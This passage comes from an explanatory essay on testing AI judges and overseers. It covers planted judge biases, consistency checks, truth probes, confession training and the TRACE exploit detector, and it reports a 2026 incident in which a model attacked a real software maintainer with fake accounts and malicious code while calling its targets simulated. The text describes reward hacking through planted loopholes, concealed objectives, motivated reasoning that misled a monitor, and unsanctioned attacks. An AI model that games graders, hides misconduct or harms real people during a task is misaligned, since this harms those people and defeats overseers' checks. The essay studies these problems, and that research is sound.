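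A team can reduce the leak by choosing old decisions whose outcomes became public only after the model's training data ended. These cases keep the long delay between decision and outcome, but they are much rarer, and the model may still have read partial evidence from the years in between. If the historical record wrongly lists a harmful lining as a success, the test will count a judge's correct rejection as a false alarm.

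### Biases planted in the judge

Experimenters can also choose the judge's weakness themselves. This can stand in for either an idealized overseer or later consequences, because the experimenters know exactly which part of a score is undeserved. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built such a judge from two parts:

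R(y) = C(y) + α b(y).

C(y) is the ordinary score that a language model gives output y using a written marking scheme. b(y) is 1 if y has a feature that the experimenters chose and 0 if it doesn't. α sets the size of the bonus and was 0.5 in the main experiments, so the average difference between R and C is half the share of outputs with the feature. An average difference of 0.4, for example, means that 80% of the outputs have it.

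The four features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on each feature in two settings, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the planted bias. The effect was largest on the health questions when the bias favoured self-praise. The model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark before training, 47.4 after training without the planted bias, and 36.1 after training with it.

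Because the experimenters know what to look for, they can also estimate when the exploitation begins. It started at training step 68 in one run and step 478 in another, and earlier when good answers already tended to have the favoured feature. They used these estimates to test methods for detecting exploits from training logs that didn't show the planted bonus. The best detector, an AI agent that compared early and late outputs, was off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that read the logs one step at a time each missed three of the six cases.

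The stand-in here, C, is a judge with its own biases. Wang and colleagues call it an operational reference for quality. One of their results shows why a second judge may not help. In the instruction setting, a model trained with the self-praise bias scored much lower than the cleanly trained model on a test of following instructions (23.7 against 33.3), but slightly higher on a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers (10.5 against 8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favors some of the same patterns.

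A word game avoids this doubt because a program can compute V exactly. In *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, a language model plays a version of Codenames. It gives a one-word clue, and a simulated partner guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue until it guesses a forbidden one. V is the number of good words the partner guesses before that. The researchers give each simulated overseer a known flaw and have it predict V.

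A model trained with a flawless overseer averaged 3.29 good words. A model trained with an overseer that ignored two of the four forbidden words averaged only 2.78, although that overseer's average estimate was 4.22. The researchers then added a reward for widening the gap between the flawed overseer's score and a flawless one's. The true average fell to 1.73, while the flawed overseer's estimate fell only to 4.00. Without the added reward, a training method may look safe only because the model hasn't yet found the overseer's weakness.

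Adding a second model to criticise the clues fully compensated for the overseer that ignored forbidden words. The true average was 2.95, or 2.87 when the first model had the additional reward. The critic did not help an overseer that considered every word but underestimated how close some forbidden words were to the clue, because that overseer made the same mistake when judging the criticisms.

### Contradictions between approved answers

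A red team can sometimes show that a judge has approved a mistake without knowing the correct answer. If the judge approves a report that the coating contains lead and another that it contains none, one of the reports must be wrong.

Fluri and colleagues state the general rule. Suppose that whenever some questions x₁, x₂, … are related in a way P, their correct answers must be related in a way Q. If a model f gives answers such that

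P(x₁, x₂, …) is true but Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) is false,

then at least one of its answers is wrong. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster who gives it a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

The first test was on Leela, a chess program that plays better than any person. Rotating a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who should win. Yet in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than half a point on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). A beginner could recognise these mistakes, although no person could have said which evaluation was right.

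In the forecasting test, GPT-4 was much less consistent. It gave the probability that an event would happen and, separately, the probability that it would not. In 10.9% of cases, their sum differed from 1 by more than 0.2. When the model was told to consider both versions of the question together, the figure fell to 2.9%, but contradictions between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The models are old, but the result is a reason not to treat success on one consistency check as evidence of consistency in general.

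A red team can test a judge by collecting two sets of answers to the same 200 questions, keeping only answers the judge approves. Suppose the sets contradict each other on 60 questions. At least one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong, so the judge has approved at least 60 wrong answers out of 400, or 15%. The contradictions don't show which answers are wrong. All 60 could be in one set, which would then be wrong 30% of the time, or they could be split evenly between the two.

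The true number may be much higher, because an error that both sets share causes no contradiction. If the sets also give the same wrong answer to 40 other questions, another 80 answers are wrong and the total is at least 140, or 35%, but the red team still sees only 60 contradictions.

The shared errors can be estimated if the two sets make mistakes independently and their answers are usually correct. If every question has a yes-or-no answer and each set is wrong with probability e, independent sets contradict each other with probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this to 60/200 gives e ≈ 0.18 or e ≈ 0.82. The lower value implies about 74 wrong answers instead of 60, but choosing it requires some outside reason to think that the answers are usually correct, because contradictions alone can't distinguish two sets that are mostly right from two that are mostly wrong. Independence is also unlikely if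 the same judge selected both sets.

### Errors that every judge shares

Because the *Tampered ML* researchers know which version in each pair is the original, their results show how often a judge is wrong without contradicting itself. A judge that sees a pair in both orders contradicts itself if it picks the original only once, but not if it picks the altered version both times. Claude Opus 4.6 was right both times on 43% of the pairs, and right on about 66% of all individual showings. Each pair it got right in only one order counts as half a pair toward the 66%, so these made up about 2 × (66 − 43) = 46% of the pairs. It got the remaining 11% or so wrong both times.

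For this model, checking for contradictions would have exposed about four-fifths of the pairs with an error. For a stronger judge with scores of 78% and 87%, the same calculation gives 18% contradictory and 4% consistently wrong. Some of that 4% may be invalid pairs, in which the judge was right to prefer the altered version.

Different judges share errors too. In Shi and colleagues' data, the unaided human committee and the main comparison model were both wrong on 22% of the items. The errors of two different AI models were more strongly correlated (0.60) than those of people and a model (0.41). On these tasks, a red team that already uses a model and can add only one more judge would therefore do better to add people than a second model.

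*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) shows the extreme case in a small sample. In ten episodes, an AI agent committed to an action too early, and the benchmark's own scoring marked all ten as failures. Two language models judged the same episodes and passed every one. If the researchers had relied on these two judges alone, they would have seen perfect agreement and missed all ten failures.

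Shared errors can also distort a study's own count of how often a judge fails. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, report that 33 of 505 confirmed exploits passed review, and that their count leaves out any exploit that both of their panels missed. The reported miss rate is 33/505, or 6.5%. If there were 50 uncounted cases, all of them would also be misses, and the rate would be 83/555, or 15%. In general it would be

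(33 + u) / (505 + u)

for u uncounted cases, which rises with every one of them. If the confirmed cases are correct, 6.5% is therefore a lower bound, and the study's data provide no upper bound.

Ecologists estimate how many animals they haven't seen by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. A red team could estimate how many exploits it missed the same way. Suppose one panel finds 80 exploits, another finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The second panel found 48 of the first panel's 80, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all exploits, there are 60/0.6 = 100. The two lists contain 92 different exploits, so both panels missed about 8. This assumes that the panels miss exploits independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, as the positive correlations in Shi and colleagues' data suggest, the number missed is higher.

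### From the stand-in to the real case

When a red team finds a proxy failure, it has shown that the judge approves at least one bad output of that kind. When it finds none, concluding that the judge would also catch real failures requires assuming that any system able to produce a real failure the judge approves could also produce a proxy failure the judge approves.

The premise is fairly plausible for version (a) of the coating, because a red team can recreate the reviewers' ignorance by using a known toxin and hiding the laboratory results. It is much less plausible for version (b), where nobody has any evidence. The team can only test with toxins that chemists have since learned to recognise, and these may have been the easiest to recognise.

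Experiments suggest that results from one stand-in may not carry over even to another stand-in. Both kinds of help in Shi and colleagues' experiments raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about fairness. But one of them, offering several candidate answers, lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on factual questions, for which the assisting model could not search the web. A team that had tested only the fairness questions would have recommended this help for the factual ones. The effects of the planted biases also varied with the task. A preference for a particular format led to exploitation when the model was learning to follow instructions, but not when it was learning to answer health questions. The reverse was true of a preference for phrases of blessing.

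Small changes to the judge can also matter. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* tested a strong reasoning model as a judge with and without the policy document that the agents were supposed to follow. With the document, the judge became too strict, and its score against the human labels fell by 0.156, to 0.580. A weaker judge's results hardly changed. A miss rate therefore applies only to the judge and instructions it was measured with, and a developer who changes either has to measure it again.

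Whether a red team finds failures also depends on how hard it looks. Fluri and colleagues first searched for contradictions in Leela's evaluations by trying random positions. When they used an algorithm that kept modifying the positions with the largest contradictions, they found up to nine times as many serious contradictions in the same program. A developer whose red team tries random inputs could easily conclude that a judge is reliable, even though training against that judge would amount to a far more thorough search.

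*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* argues that anyone who generalises from a sandwiching experiment should explain why the method worked and why the same mechanism would work in the real case. Its example is a judge assessing a draft law, who must read the whole text, predict the law's effects, and decide whether they serve its stated purpose. An AI assistant could take over the reading and much of the prediction. If an experiment shows that assistants reliably make up for careless reading, that is some evidence about long documents in general, but not about a judge who reads everything and misjudges whether the effects are desirable.

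The same limit applies to the water company. The red team can test whether the company's reviewers overlook toxins by hiding a laboratory result from them. But in version (c), the reviewers disagree only about values, so the red team has no correct answer to hide, and two reviewers who contradict each other may both have judged well.

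## Testing whether a model knows its output is bad

A hidden laboratory result can show that the coating in version (a) is bad, but not whether the model had any information about the toxin. Researchers have tried to read such information from the numbers a model computes, train models to report it, and infer it from how a model behaves when interrupted.

### Probes

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations as input and returns a single number. The usual kind computes

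p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations and σ converts the result into a probability. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that p is near 1 on statements they have labelled true and near 0 on those they have labelled false. The weights amount to a direction in the space of activations, which is why the literature speaks of "truth directions". To test the coating model, someone would feed it the proposal followed by the sentence "This coating releases a toxin" and read off p.

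A probe can need very little data. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computes its direction as an average displacement over fifty labelled examples, without training a classifier.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also built lie detectors this way in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained probes on simple cases, such as a model following instructions to be honest or to deceive, then tested them on harder ones, in which Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

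They still considered this too weak for a robust defence. One reason is that most flags can be wrong when deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, the probe flags at least 95 of them, along with about 999 honest ones, so only about one flag in eleven is correct. The flags are accurate enough for choosing which responses to review, but not for concluding that a particular response was a lie.

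### A probe for truth and a probe for belief

A probe can also learn the wrong property. Suppose the coating model's activations include two numbers for every statement. The number t is 1 if the model's information supports the statement and −1 if it counts against it. The number b is 1 if a typical reviewer would believe the statement and −1 if not. Developers train a probe on 1,000 statements that reviewers can check easily. The reviewers are right about all of them, so t = b every time. The developers then apply the probe to 100 claims about new coatings, 20 of which the reviewers wrongly believe.

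| Statements | Accuracy of a probe that reads t | Accuracy of a probe that reads b |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training statements | 100% | 100% |
| 80 coating claims that reviewers judge correctly | 100% | 100% |
| 20 false coating claims that reviewers believe | 100% | 0% |

The two probes correspond to the direct translator and the human simulator. The belief probe is right on 80% of the coating claims, but it fails on every claim for which a red team needs it.

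Training usually produces a mixture of the two. The standard methods favor small weights, so the probe relies more on whichever property has larger values in the activations. If the activations contain t and 3b, the smallest weights that separate the training statements are in the ratio 1 to 3, and the probe's output is proportional to t + 9b. For a false claim that reviewers believe, this is −1 + 9 = 8, so the probe classifies the claim as true. If the activations contain t and b at equal size, the output for the same claim is 0, which doesn't classify it either way.

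Nobody knows the sizes in a real model, but language models learn by imitating human text, which is a reason to expect human belief to be prominent. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that truth probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts.

Researchers have seen probes fail to track truth in simpler cases. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain factual statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 classified true statements as false and false ones as true. Perhaps these probes had learned whether the words in a sentence belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do even in "Paris is not in France". The problem disappeared in the middle layers. The researchers could detect the reversal because they had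 the right answers for the negated statements.

### Searching without labels

Since human labels can teach a probe about human belief, one might try to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues did so in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wrote each yes-or-no question out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the model's activations for both. They then looked for a probe whose two outputs, p₊ and p₋, behave like the probabilities of a statement and its negation, by minimising

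(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes the probe for answering 0.5 to everything. To keep the probe from just relying on the last word, they first subtracted the "Yes" texts' average activations from each "Yes" text's activations, and did the same for the "No" texts.

Across six models and ten datasets, the method was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when misleading prompts led a model to answer wrongly. But the formula doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe with a perfect score keeps it when all its answers are reversed.

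In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and other Google DeepMind researchers proved that the formula doesn't favour truth over other properties. If f(q) is any feature of a question q that is either 1 or 0, a probe with p₊ = f(q) and p₋ = 1 − f(q) has a loss of zero. One such feature is whether a reviewer would answer yes to the question. A linear probe may not be able to read every feature, so what the search finds depends on which ones are prominent in the activations. When the researchers added a character's opinion to each text, the method often found that opinion instead of the correct answer.

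More recent work looks for consistency across many questions at once. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from each other, then trains the model on them. On some benchmarks this worked about as well as training on the correct labels. The method couldn't recover an arbitrary preference, such as liking poems that mention the sun, because nothing led the model to group poems that way. But a reviewer's beliefs are presumably about as easy to predict from one another as the truth is, so requiring this kind of coherence doesn't rule out the belief probe either.

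### Models built to know better than they answer

To test such methods, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers even though it demonstrably has the right ones. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the text and to answer correctly otherwise. They then tested whether probes trained on the contexts without "Bob" could recover the correct answers in the contexts with it.

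The best method closed 89% of the gap in performance between the two kinds of context, or 75% when the questions were harder than those in the probe's training data. So the probes were mostly reading information that the models had but weren't using in their answers. This is encouraging, but these models still had to answer the same kinds of question correctly whenever Bob was absent. That requirement favored continuing to compute the right answer, and it is missing when a coating model is trained only on reviewers' scores.

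*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) imitates the diamond in the vault more closely. Its four text datasets describe situations together with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In some examples every measurement is positive because the outcome occurred, and in others because something tampered with the measurements. The task is to tell these two cases apart, given a model that predicts the measurements well and some easy examples known to be free of tampering. The paper's techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

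In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers and collaborators trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal this. Four teams then ran open-ended investigations of the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, and the fourth had no access to the model's internals or training data. The exercise is unusually close to what a red team would want to do, since the hidden objective was reward exploitation itself. But the successful teams could search training documents that described the biases, and a developer who accidentally trains a model on a flawed judge has no such documents.

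All these experiments score a method against answers the experimenters already had, because they either chose questions with known answers or put the secret into the model themselves. As with other stand-ins, a red team has to assume that the results carry over to outputs that every judge approves. The belief probe shows how that assumption can fail without lowering any score the team could measure.

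### Describing activations in words

A probe answers one fixed question, but *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained to answer any question about another model's activations. An activation oracle takes the activations and a question in ordinary language, and returns a written answer. It is usually a copy of the model under study with some extra training. During training, the researchers know the correct answers from the text that produced the activations. The oracles worked in situations unlike their training, and they matched or beat the best existing methods on benchmarks for auditing models.

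For version (a), someone could give an oracle the model's activations during the proposal and ask whether the coating has a hidden danger. A clear "yes" would be worth following up, but a "no" could have several causes. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what information the activations contain from whether the oracle can report it, and studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. Such an oracle could fail to report a toxin even when the activations represent it.

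Activation oracles can also give answers too vague to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of their free-text answers had this problem. Some researchers reduce errors by sampling several answers and keeping only those that mostly agree, but this doesn't help when an oracle misses the same thing in every sample.

Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for questions with known answers. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a written description. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If its attempt is ĥ, and h̄ is the average activation, the usual measure of success is

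1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²,

summed over many activations. It is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if it is no better than always guessing the average.

A high score shows that the description carries information about the activation, but not that each sentence in it is true. A false sentence can still help the reconstructor if the verbalizer uses it consistently. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that these descriptions contain false claims about the text the model was reading, at a rate that does not fall with training. Researchers can catch those claims by checking the text, but they have no such check on a claim that the model privately considers a coating toxic.

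### Training a model to confess

A simpler approach would be to have the model report its own misconduct, which OpenAI researchers tried to train in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After a version of GPT-5 had given its ordinary answer, they asked it for a confession, a second output that had to list the instructions it should have followed and say whether it had broken any. A judge rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it could lower the reward for the original answer. The model could therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn more by admitting it.

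In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model both misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. How good this result is depends on how often the model misbehaved. It left 11% of its misbehaviour unconfessed if it misbehaved in 40% of cases (4.4/40), but 44% if it misbehaved in only 10%.

The method relies on the hope that telling the truth is the easiest way to score well on a confession. That seems reasonable when the judge can check the confession against the record, for instance by seeing whether an agent edited the test files. In the coating example, the judge would know no more about the toxin than the original reviewers did, so a model that falsely claimed good conduct would earn full marks, as the human simulator's answers do. This agrees with Friedl and colleagues' theorem that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest agent.

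### Exploits that take less effort than the task

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often have another model read it for signs of cheating. This fails if the reasoning looks innocent. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that doesn't depend on the reasoning's content. If an exploit is easier than the task, the model should be able to earn its reward long before the reasoning is complete.

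Their method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning off at various points, forces the model to answer immediately, and records the average reward at each point. The score is the area under the curve of these rewards. As an invented example, suppose a model is cut off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its reasoning. If it is solving the problem, its average rewards might be 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, for a mean of 0.34. If it is copying a leaked answer, they might be 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, for a mean of 0.88. The researchers flag a response if its score is higher than the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

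The researchers planted loopholes to test this. In some mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. In others, the grading program accepted any negative number as correct, and models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result. For code, the grader accepted any program that contained the word "else". They identified exploits by changing the leaked answer to a wrong one, or by closing the loophole in the grader, and checking whether the response still succeeded.

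The tests measured detection by F1, which is 1 if a detector catches every exploit and flags nothing else. One test trained a small model on problems with leaked answers and then mixed problems with and without the leak. On mathematics, TRACE reached nearly 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the model that read the reasoning scored less than 0.1. Grouping responses by their TRACE scores also let a language model identify the planted loophole, which would help a red team that doesn't know what to look for.

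An early reward shows that the model had a rewarded answer before it wrote most of its reasoning, but not that it had any information that the answer was illegitimate. The curve looks the same if the problem is easy or if the model pads its reasoning, and Wang and colleagues warn that both could confuse the test. They also expect that penalising high scores in training would teach the model to exploit loopholes only at the end of its reasoning.

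The test suits exploits that take less work than the task itself. When the researchers replaced a leaked answer of 12 with 3×3 + 3, models needed more training to exploit it and tended to write the calculation down, so a reader could catch them. Forging the camera footage in the vault takes more work than guarding the diamond, so a model that did it would get a low TRACE score, like an honest one.

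### An attack the model called harmful when asked

A serious incident in 2026 shows how hard it is to establish what a model knew. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by having it look for a hidden piece of data in a simulated network, but the test environment had access to the real internet. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking simulated.

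No judge had approved the attack, so it isn't strictly a reward exploit, but it raises the question the knowledge definition depends on, which is what the agent knew. In August, UK AISI wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

In October 2026 the institute published experiments on this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The experiments started from the moment when the model was about to submit the malicious code. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the scope of the exercise and that an attack would affect real people. They let one copy of the model continue the task for up to 50 turns while another program simulated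 the internet. They asked a separate copy about the maintainer.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16 clarifications, the copies that continued the task attacked, or prepared to attack, in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, but it showed more signs of suspecting a test.

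The result depends partly on which question the researchers ask. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between how three models, including Mythos 5, answered and how they behaved.

The answers show that the model could draw the right conclusion from the information in front of it, but not that it had done so when it acted. The copy that answered was not the copy that attacked, and the question may have prompted the thought. Similarly, when a passenger asks whether the road is icy, a driver who has just taken a bend too fast may agree at once without having thought about ice until then.

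Under the knowledge definition, much therefore depends on how strictly one reads K, the information that the producer uses in choosing its output. The separate answers don't settle whether K included the harm if K covers only what influenced the choice, but they are good evidence that it did if K covers whatever the model would have recognised with a moment's attention. The broader reading is closer to negligence than to deceit. It also fits the models' reasoning, which mentioned real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model.

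Anthropic obtained more direct evidence from an earlier incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The company first attributed the incident to the model's belief that it was in a simulation, but withdrew that explanation in September 2026 because it relied too much on what the model had said. Its researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Since both figures come from the same replays, the model must have both written that the target might be real and acted outside the exercise in at least 33% of them (88 + 45 − 100). In those replays, the model's own reasoning included the possibility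 of harm while it acted. Telling the model bluntly that the target was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by that route.

The researchers also showed each piece of evidence from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5. These copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, whereas the model's reasoning during the run had clearly done so about 1% of the time. The model was able to recognise the evidence but didn't use that ability in context.

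The model called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because such descriptions can be false, and says it puts more trust in the model's reasoning and its answers to questions.

But those answers depended on when and how the model was asked. Soon after Mythos 5 decided on the upload, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88% of its answers, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did. It was also more willing to acknowledge harm when told that its answer would stay private (27% against 13%). A tester who questioned the model only at the end, and not in private, would probably have concluded that it didn't know its actions could cause harm.

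Järviniemi and colleagues found the same drift in their replays. The longer Mythos 5 pursued the attack, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this. Another model reviewed the 25 runs and found that the evidence pointed towards a real maintainer in 18 of them and supported Mythos 5 in only one. Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons. It frequently argued that the maintainer must be artificial because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files. All the invalid arguments the researchers found favoured continuing the attack.

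They call this motivated reasoning and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. Anthropic found examples of such reasoning in its training runs, but they did not become more common during training, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation. If a model can talk itself out of what the evidence shows, its sincere answer is a poor guide to what information it had. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning persuaded it too.

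The water company would do best to question the coating model before the model argues for its proposal, and to ask several fresh copies, wording the question differently each time. If any of them mentions a toxin, the company can send a sample to a laboratory without first deciding whether the model really knew the coating was toxic. The company still has to test the coating if none of them mentions one.
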